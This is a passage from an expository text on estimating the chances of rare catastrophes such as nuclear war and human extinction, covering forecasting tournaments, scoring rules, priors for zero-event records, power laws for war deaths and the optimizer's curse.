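| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | about 20,000 |

IARPA's tournament had 344 questions in three years, and its organisers tried to avoid improbable events. Half a million forecasts don't make up for that, because there were about 1,400 per question, all resolved by the same outcome. If a war breaks out, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong. Even separate questions may not be independent, since one crisis can settle several at once.

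A tournament's scoring rule makes small probabilities even harder to judge. Under the form of the Brier score used earlier, a forecaster who says q when the true chance is p loses 2(q − p)² per question on average. The loss is 0.02 for saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent, but only 0.00016 for saying 1 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent, although the second estimate is ten times too high. Over 1,000 questions, the tenfold error adds up to a loss of 0.16, about the same as giving heads a 78 per cent chance on one toss of a fair coin. Under the logarithmic score, the loss from the tenfold error is about a third of the loss from saying 60 per cent instead of 50.

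Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, similarly criticise Brier scores, which they think put too much weight on questions about common events. They also warn that a forecaster who wants to top a ranking may do better by gambling than by being honest. Suppose ten independent events each have a 2 per cent chance of happening. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of them happens, and in that case a forecaster who said zero every time will beat one who honestly said 2 per cent. A forecaster can therefore score well on improbable events while giving them probabilities that are much too low.

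### Events that happen early

A record can also mislead if someone examines it too soon. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of large earthquakes in parts of California over the following 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10 per cent. Places that have not had a large earthquake can't count as successes until 2038, because one may still come, so for now the Ridgecrest earthquake may make the survey's forecasts look too low.

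In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance that each would happen by its deadline. Even these perfect forecasts seemed too low whenever he checked them before all the deadlines had passed, because events that happen enter the record at once, while events that don't happen enter it only at their deadlines.

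Counting only settled questions can make accurate forecasts look too low. Take 1,000 possible disasters that are each correctly given a 5 per cent chance of happening within twenty years, at a constant yearly risk. After five years, about 13 have happened and the other 987 questions are still open, so all 13 settled questions are "5 per cent" events that occurred. If we add 1,000 older forecasts of 5 per cent whose deadlines have passed, and 50 of those events happened, the total is 63 out of 1,013, or 6.2 per cent.

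Lehmann found the same distortion in real data he collected from Metaculus in August 2024. Of 2,018 events, only 35 had deadlines still in the future, such as the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 50 per cent, but it would more than double a rate of 1 per cent.

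The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. Forecasters can also give a probability for each year, so that part of the forecast can be scored now. The nuclear panel's question has this problem because a war that killed 10 million people would settle it as a "yes" immediately, but nobody can record a "no" before 2045.

When researchers test AI systems on old questions, early resolution gives away answers. Paleka and colleagues mention a test that used only questions settled by January 2024, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have been settled so early only if the war had started, so a system that knows how the test works can answer it without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that set had resolved early,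 and that at least 10 per cent in another set were trivial for the same reason. Values of a and b fitted to such a test would partly reflect the leaked answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

IARPA's questions were about elections, treaties and currencies. The XPT also included questions about extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold particular views about the distant future.

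From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. For questions that could not be scored for decades, they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. That gives people a reason to think hard, but it doesn't reward accuracy about the event itself.

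Experts put the probability of extinction from any cause at 6 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. They also differed on extinction caused by AI, for which the AI experts' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

Four months of discussion did not bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling because participants who were weighing evidence carefully should have treated the other side's view as evidence. They suspect that people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where they could not be proved wrong for a long time. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

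A more charitable explanation is that both sides already knew the main arguments, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change their estimates. Either way, an analyst should not extremize the tournament's medians on the ground that each participant had separate evidence, since the participants had spent months sharing it.

### What the first scored questions revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

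| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Average | 24.6 per cent | 9.7 per cent |

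An average of 24.6 per cent isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who thinks five outcomes are equally likely will give 20 per cent to whichever one occurs. The direction is more informative, because AI systems did better than both groups expected on all four questions. The Olympiad result may also reflect Lehmann's bias, as it could be scored in 2025 only because it came so early. The pattern remains without it, with averages of 30 and 12.2 per cent.

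On each of the four questions, the experts assigned the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four measured the same surge in AI ability, so the evidence for the experts is closer to the ratio on a single question. These results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only one of the things an extinction estimate depends on.

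On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Toning down every expert forecast would therefore have improved the hydrogen forecast but made the AI forecasts less accurate.

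The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

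Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even their combined forecasts did no better than the trend formula. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Even if thirty-eight questions had passed without a single event, that would only rule out rates above about 8 per cent, so the result does not justify giving catastrophe a probability of zero.

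The institute had mainly hoped to find a link between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, but so far accuracy on the 38 questions has shown almost no correlation with those estimates. The more accurate forecasters gave neither much lower nor higher estimates of extinction than the others, so the analyst cannot use this result to argue that more skilled forecasters give lower estimates.

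A weak relationship could still exist. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. The 38 questions also measure skill only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

Later evidence on AI is similar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

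The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. The imbalance is even greater for the questions about catastrophe. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and humanity's survival to 2031 would fit both their forecast and almost everyone else's.

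The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the 22 people in its later project on AI to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Those answers can show which side's expectations about AI are proving wrong, but they can't provide a value of a or b for extinction.

### Weighting the experts instead of correcting them

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst based in the Netherlands, developed a different use for questions with known answers. His method, the classical model, leaves each expert's judgement unchanged and uses the expert's answers to those questions to weight it.

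The experts first answer perhaps ten calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high value, and they should see a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the high one. The analyst then counts where the true answers fell. An expert's calibration score is the probability of a mismatch between these counts and the stated chances at least as large as the one observed, if the expert's ranges were sound. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

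Suppose an expert answers ten questions and two of the true answers fall outside the expert's ranges, one on each side, with the other eight split evenly above and below the expert's middle values. The expert's calibration score is 0.83. A colleague with six true answers outside the ranges, three on each side, and the rest again split evenly, scores 0.0018. Even if the colleague's ranges were three times as informative, the first expert would still get about 150 times the weight.

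The weights might reward luck on those particular questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 by cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and scoring the weighted panel on the rest. In 26 of 33 studies, the weighted panel did better than one that weighted every expert equally. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would occur about one time in a thousand.

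The method suits estimates of quantities, such as the number of people a given attack would kill, but is less useful for estimating the probability that the attack happens. A well-calibrated expert who gives 90 per cent ranges for ten questions should miss about one. The questions therefore test whether experts can judge a 1 in 10 chance, but not whether they can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. An expert could also know a great deal about missile stockpiles but have no special insight into whether leaders would use them.

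Tournament results justify a similar but cruder step for the nuclear panel. The XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on questions with answers, so an analyst has no good reason to ignore either group. Averaging the nuclear experts' 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent on the log-odds scale gives 2.3 per cent. The result is 3.4 per cent if the experts get three times the weight, and 1.5 per cent if the superforecasters do.

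The middle figure is close to the 2.6 per cent that comes from halving the odds, but the reasoning is different. An analyst who averages the two groups has to claim only that nobody has shown which group is better at this kind of question, not that experts exaggerate. If both groups are wrong in the same direction, the average will be wrong too, and no tournament has included enough questions about rare disasters to show whether they are.

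## Base rates for events that have never happened

Averaging the two groups' forecasts can't remove an error that they share. A base rate might, because it comes from history instead of anyone's judgement. But from 1945 to 2024 nuclear weapons never killed 10 million people, so the frequency of the panel's catastrophe is 0 in 79 years, which doesn't mean it is impossible. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way in classical statistics to estimate a rate from a count of zero. Besides the count, the analyst needs a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each rate was before looking at the record.

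### How zero events can give a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible probability as equally plausible before any trials. Under his rule of succession, something that has happened S times in N trials has a (S + 1)/(N + 2) chance of happening on the next one. After 79 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of one in the following year would be 1 in 81.

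An estimate from Laplace's rule depends on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as a single trial gives a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48 per cent. They avoid this problem by replacing trials with a constant rate λ, the average number of events per year.

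At a rate of λ, the chance of no event in T years is e^(−λT). Laplace's prior gives every λ the same weight. The analyst then multiplies each weight by the chance that this λ would have produced 79 quiet years, so high rates lose most of their weight. Averaged over the weights that remain, the chance that the next t years are also quiet is

∫ e^(−λ(T + t)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. With T = 79 and t = 21, this is 79/100, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 is 21 per cent.

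Harold Jeffreys, a British statistician, proposed a prior that gives each rate λ a weight of 1/√λ and therefore favours low rates. After T quiet years, the integral of λ^(−1/2) e^(−λT) is √(π/T), so the chance of 21 more quiet years after the first 79 is √(79/100), or 89 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe in those 21 years is therefore 11 per cent, about half of Laplace's figure from the same record.

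More generally, a weight of λ^(s−1) gives a chance of (T/(T + t))^s that the quiet continues for another t years. Here s acts like the number of imaginary catastrophes added to the record. Laplace adds one and Jeffreys adds half of one. An s of 0.22 would reproduce the experts' 5 per cent, and 0.04 would give roughly the superforecasters' 1 per cent. An s of 0 implies no risk, which Sevilla and Erdil reject as absurd. The analyst can't determine which s to use from the 79 years of quiet.

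The choice of prior matters much less when there are past events to count. Sevilla and Erdil used the dates of Chile's 14 most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, going back to 1906, to estimate the chance of another before 2030. Two priors gave estimates of 56 and 60 per cent.

When an event has never happened, the best way to estimate its probability is to use whatever else is known. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. Laplace's rule puts the next patient's risk at 1 in 169, or 0.6 per cent. But the old agent caused a reaction in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and a prior based on that figure puts the new agent's risk at 0.022 per cent, 27 times lower than the estimate from Laplace's rule.

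Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a high figure to be on the safe side. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme with about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 5.3 per cent using the average rate of false positives, but 1.8 per cent using the highest plausible rate, so the "cautious" assumption made the danger look smaller.

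### When the clock starts

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. After 19 years without a collapse, the rule gives a 1 in 21 chance that the tower falls down the following year. That is far too high, because the rule doesn't take into account how much engineers know about tall buildings. The paper concludes that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

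The example also shows why the start date matters. Counting the centuries before 2003 would make a collapse seem much less likely, but the Gherkin didn't exist then, so it couldn't have collapsed. Similarly, two countries can't fight a nuclear war until both have the weapons, which suggests starting in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The table gives the chance of a nuclear catastrophe in the 21 years after 2024 for three start dates.

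| Start | Quiet years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, first nuclear weapons | 79 | 21 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 1949, first Soviet test | 75 | 22 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 1991, end of the Soviet Union | 33 | 39 per cent | 22 per cent |

Someone might choose 1991 because they think the world became safer then. But that throws away 46 quiet years, and the estimate nearly doubles.

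More seriously, the rule ignores how bad the event is. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have not killed 10 million people, 100 million people or everyone, so the rule gives all three outcomes the same 21 per cent. The worse outcomes must be less likely, because every war that kills 100 million people also kills at least 10 million. So neither Laplace's figure nor Jeffreys's can be a good estimate for all three.

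### Quiet years and dangerous weeks

A constant rate also implies that 1962 was no more dangerous than 1995. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy told an aide that the chance of the Soviets going to war had been between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) thinks one could argue for either figure, even with what historians now know.

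If most of the risk comes from crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. Suppose a crisis as bad as the Cuban missile crisis occurs once every 79 years on average. The chance that one leads to war within 21 years is then 0.3 per cent using Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 per crisis, or 12 per cent using Kennedy's highest estimate of 1 in 2. Having survived one such crisis is weak evidence of who was right, since even Kennedy's highest estimate left a 50 per cent chance of avoiding war.

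The nuclear panel didn't assume a constant rate either. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full report on that survey, says the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent. The median expert also thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. For a single expert who held all these views, the 5 per cent would be a weighted average of 10 per cent with an invasion and 3.3 per cent without one.

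### The experts' estimate beside the record

The table compares the panel's answers with several estimates based on past events. The data on the world wars come from a database of wars between 1816 and 2014, and Scouras reports Hellman's estimate as a yearly risk of between 1 and 2 in 1,000.

| Basis | Event | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 79 quiet years, Laplace | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 21 per cent |
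| 79 quiet years, Jeffreys | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 11 per cent |
| Two world wars in 199 years | Another war on that scale, nuclear or not | 19 per cent |
| One Cuban crisis in 79 years | Such a crisis leads to war | 0.3 to 12 per cent |
| Hellman | Such a crisis leads to nuclear use | 2 to 4 per cent |
| American public, median | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 10 per cent |
| Experts, median | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 5 per cent |
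| Superforecasters, median | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 1 per cent |

The simple counts do not support halving the experts' 5 per cent, because they all give higher figures. Adjusting the 5 per cent towards Laplace's or Jeffreys's figure would raise it. The low figures depend on someone's judgement, either about how dangerous a crisis is or about the whole question.

Seventy-nine years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for halving the experts' estimate. If the yearly risk had always matched that estimate, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would have been 82 per cent. At half that risk, it would have been 91 per cent. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would now be 52 per cent sure of the lower one. The experts also knew about those 79 years when they answered, so using them to lower the estimate would count them twice.

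None of this shows that the 5 per cent is too low. Laplace's rule overestimated the danger of the Gherkin, and experts on nuclear war know things about deterrence and arsenals that a count leaves out. But anyone who lowers the estimate has to justify doing so with that kind of knowledge, because the record doesn't support a lower figure.

Earlier surveys are no better as evidence that experts exaggerate. Williams and colleagues describe one from 2005 in which 79 security experts gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack occurred, but if the median estimate was right, there was an 80 per cent chance of that outcome.

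Forecasters in the XPT disagreed about which events to count toward the base rate of nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most put the rate at zero, while some included any hostile use of nuclear weapons and counted one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate events. Others excluded both bombings because they happened during a world war. One team found that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

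### Extrapolating from smaller wars

Smaller events can provide a base rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Asteroids are the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to its energy, so they can estimate how often one large enough to end civilisation should hit Earth.

Researchers often model war deaths with a power law, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 0.5, a war ten times as deadly is about three times as rare, whether the step is from one million deaths to ten million or from 800 million to 8 billion. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted such a curve to past wars. On his curve, a war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. The second death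 toll is about 225 times the first, but the chance of reaching it is only 17 times smaller.

Stephen Clare used Braumoeller's work to estimate about a 1 per cent chance that a war causes human extinction over 77 years, or 0.012 per cent a year. In *Can a war cause human extinction* (2024), Vasco Grilo tested how much this estimate depended on the power law. Grilo took the deadliest tenth of the years in the same kind of data, measured combatants' deaths as a share of world population, and fitted 111 types of curve. The power law again gave 0.012 per cent a year. A generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that can bend downwards and stop at a maximum, gave exactly zero.

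Both curves matched the data almost perfectly, as did a hundred others, whose estimates of extinction risk ranged from zero to 15.7 per cent a year. The highest estimate can't be right, because it would have given humanity less than a one in a trillion chance of surviving the 199 years of data. The curves diverge only beyond the observed range. In the worst year on record, war killed combatants equal to 0.15 per cent of the world's population, and extinction would be several hundred times larger.

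Grilo prefers curves that bend down because a war can't kill more people than exist, while a power law allows a war with 80 billion deaths. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, said of Grilo's estimates that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". He replied that the largest wars are so few that a bend among them may be due to chance.

The estimate depends as much on how the curves are combined as on the curves used. Of the 34 that fitted best, 33 gave a risk of practically zero and one gave 0.022 per cent a year. The ordinary mean of these risks is 6 in a million, but the median and geometric mean are zero. To limit the influence of outliers, Grilo used the median of the best hundred curves, which is 1 in 16 trillion a year. But if each curve is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better choice, as it is with panels of forecasters.

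In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clare conceded that his own figure had been too high but found 1 in 16 trillion implausible. He pointed out that about a third of the data come from before 1900, when nobody could have fought a war across several continents. He also argued that the Second World War was so deadly partly because of new weapons, and that weapons have changed again since.

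### Six in a trillion or four in a million

Grilo applied the result to nuclear weapons in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024). He multiplied a 1.31 per cent yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22 per cent chance that the world then can't grow enough food, and a one in a million chance that the shortage kills everyone. The product is 1 in 1.8 billion a year. The geometric mean of that figure and the 1 in 16 trillion from past wars is about 6 in a trillion.

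The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2050 at 0.01 per cent, or about 4 in a million a year. That is 600,000 times Grilo's estimate, but they and Grilo nearly agree on the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Grilo's first two steps give a yearly chance of 0.055 per cent for a nuclear war followed by a global food shortage. The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity is equivalent to about 0.06 per cent a year.

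Most of the gap comes from how likely those catastrophes are to end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply a chance of about 1 in 180, while Grilo puts it at 1 in a million. The rest of the gap comes from averaging with the wars.

Grilo put the risk of human extinction in a year of global famine at one in a million, because a typical mammal species lasts a million years. One commenter objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, and that by the same reasoning a nuclear war would add no danger at all. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a famine would make them as vulnerable. That may be true, but nothing in the data supports one in a million specifically.

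Another commenter argued that nearly all the risk must lie outside the model. To justify an estimate of 6 in a trillion, a forecaster would have to be able to make 170 billion such predictions and expect to be wrong only once. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the estimate can't be below one in a million. Grilo replied that, for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to be missing 99.9998 per cent of the risk. The commenter didn't find that surprising, and gave the example of a program that is meant to print random digits but prints 200 zeros in a row. A bug is a far better explanation than luck, so almost all the probability of seeing those zeros also lay outside the model, which assumed the digits were random.

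This is a good argument against 6 in a trillion, but it doesn't establish 4 in a million. Scouras sees no credible way for nuclear war to kill everyone, and describes how earlier fears of extinction, from burning the atmosphere to worldwide fallout, faded as scientists learned more. Another commenter agreed that direct extinction is very unlikely but thought Grilo had left out most of the long-term danger, such as the release of biological weapons in a wrecked world.

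### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for risk outside the model. A calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

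Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed is, if anything, too low. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

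If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model behind Grilo's estimate is badly wrong, and the superforecasters are right in that case, the yearly risk rises from 6 in a trillion to about 4 in a billion. With a 10 per cent chance of error, it rises to 4 in 10 million, which is 60,000 times the original estimate and a tenth of the superforecasters' figure.

The same reasoning hardly changes the nuclear panel's estimate of 5 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance that the experts' reasoning is flawed, the overall estimate rises to 6.5 per cent if the true risk in that case is 20 per cent, and falls to 4.6 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Ord and colleagues stress that allowing for error raises an estimate only when that estimate is extremely low, because almost any other value would be higher.

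The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk if the argument fails, and someone who wants an alarming total can choose a large value for it. A separate argument for the same conclusion helps more than a better guess. Physicists gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous: any black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed.

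### Finding comparable cases for AI

Extinction from AI has no long record without catastrophe comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and no smaller catastrophes from which to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that it has no usable reference class. They treat the usefulness of reference classes as a matter of degree. Car insurers can compare many similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data they choose. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent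 AI or lose control of it.

The estimated chance of extinction from AI over the next 21 years depends heavily on the reference class. If the record starts when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it covers four years without an extinction, and Laplace's rule gives 21/25, or 84 per cent. Starting at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, gives 23 per cent. Using mammal species as the reference class gives 0.002 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using their rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, which rules out the 84 per cent estimate, but there is no similar test for choosing between the other two.

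Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. Their argument also counts against correcting the estimates, because an analyst who wants to lower an expert's 10 per cent estimate by citing a base rate must first defend the reference class.

### Records that only survivors can keep

The Earth's survival also can't show that extinction-level disasters are rare, because even if they were common, anyone looking back would be on a planet that had escaped. This problem undermined an official safety assessment of a new American particle collider. In 1999 physicists estimated the risk that the collider would create "strange matter" that consumed the Earth. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and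 Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw in this kind of argument.

Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with estimates of when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to occur, but the Earth formed fairly late. Even after correcting for observer selection, they put the limit on the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

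The same problem affects Laplace's rule. Its derivation gives less weight to high rates because they would probably have produced an event by now. But an extinction would leave no one to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find no past extinctions, whatever the rate was. On this view, the years without an extinction provide no evidence about its rate, and the analyst has only the prior.

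Less deadly catastrophes leave witnesses, and Grilo uses this to defend his war estimates. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to count the dead, but the data contain no war close to that deadly.

The nuclear panel's event is similar. At the experts' rate, 82 worlds in 100 would get through 79 years without nuclear weapons killing 10 million people. If a tenth of the catastrophes in the other 18 killed everyone, about two worlds would have no survivors, and 84 per cent of the remaining worlds, rather than 82 per cent, would have had no such catastrophe. A tenth is a much larger share than even the XPT's superforecasters imply for far deadlier wars. Observer selection therefore gives the analyst almost no reason to change the 5 per cent estimate, although it removes most of the evidence the past could provide about extinction.

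## Correcting for how threats and experts are selected

Even a forecaster with no bias will tend to overestimate whichever threat ranks highest. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) gives an example in which threat A has a 0.25 per cent chance of causing extinction and threat B has a 1 per cent chance. The forecaster estimates B at 1.1 per cent but mistakenly puts A at 2 per cent. A then ranks first, with an estimate eight times too high. If the forecaster had underestimated A instead, A would have stayed in second place and attracted little attention.

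Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when each estimate is right on average. A correction they published in 2007 gives its size for a choice among three options, measured in standard deviations of the error (about two-thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation). On average, the top estimate is too high by 0.85 if the options are equally good, by 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and by 0.07 if they are 3 apart. The effect is therefore severe when the errors are large compared with the real differences between the options.

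The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the best estimate can still be the right decision, but that it is a mistake to expect that option to turn out as well as estimated. He compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

### A simulation of 100 threats

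To see how large the curse might be for existential risks, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 2, so threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The simulation multiplies each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, which puts about two-thirds of the estimates within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100 per cent counts as 100 per cent.

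In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64 per cent chance of causing extinction, when its true chance was 0.00002 per cent. Over several thousand runs, the estimate for the top threat was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Among 100 random errors, the largest is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Each standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The threat with that error will usually rank highest unless the true risks differ by similar amounts, and in this simulation they don't.

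The overestimate also grows with the number of threats. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate was a factor of about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it was about a million. Ord's book lists ten risks, but titotal argues that the count should include threats researchers briefly considered and dismissed, since a different mistake could have put them on the list.

Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the error multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. Raising the power law's exponent from 2 to 4 made little difference, but lowering it to 1.5, which spreads the true risks further apart, noticeably reduced the overestimate. Even when the researcher underestimated every threat by a factor of 1,000 on average, the top estimate was still at least ten times too high.

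In another version, 50 of the threats were well studied, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 were speculative, with errors of two orders of magnitude. Their true probabilities came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but the well-studied threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. On these assumptions, titotal argues, someone who thought the AI estimate much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater risk. But this conclusion assumes that speculative threats are no more dangerous than well-studied ones, which is part of what people disagree about.

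### What the 50,000 depends on

A commenter on titotal's post objected that the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the range of true risks was too narrow and the range of errors too wide. The power law does keep the true risks close together. Nine in ten threats have a true probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, and there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats exceeds 1 per cent. A researcher's estimate of 5 per cent in this simulation is therefore almost certainly a mistake, because almost no threats are that dangerous.

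In reply, titotal tried an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. With these values, the true risks in one run differed by seven orders of magnitude. The median overestimate over many runs was still more than 100-fold, which is large but hundreds of times smaller than the original 60,000-fold.

The next table shows how much the typical overestimate of the top threat out of 100 depends on these two assumptions. The true risks and the errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The spreads are standard deviations in orders of magnitude, and 0.43 is the spread of the true risks in titotal's main simulation.

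| Spread of true risks | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 9 times | 200 times | 80,000 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 59 times | 31,000 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 13 times | 3,500 times |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 6 times | 600 times |

Every figure is above 1, so the direction of the correction is fairly secure if the estimates have no bias on this scale, but its size could be anything from less than a factor of two to many thousands. The simulation applies a power law across different kinds of threat, whereas the power laws for earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks each describe the sizes of one kind of event. If the argument is wrong, titotal expects the power law to be the reason.

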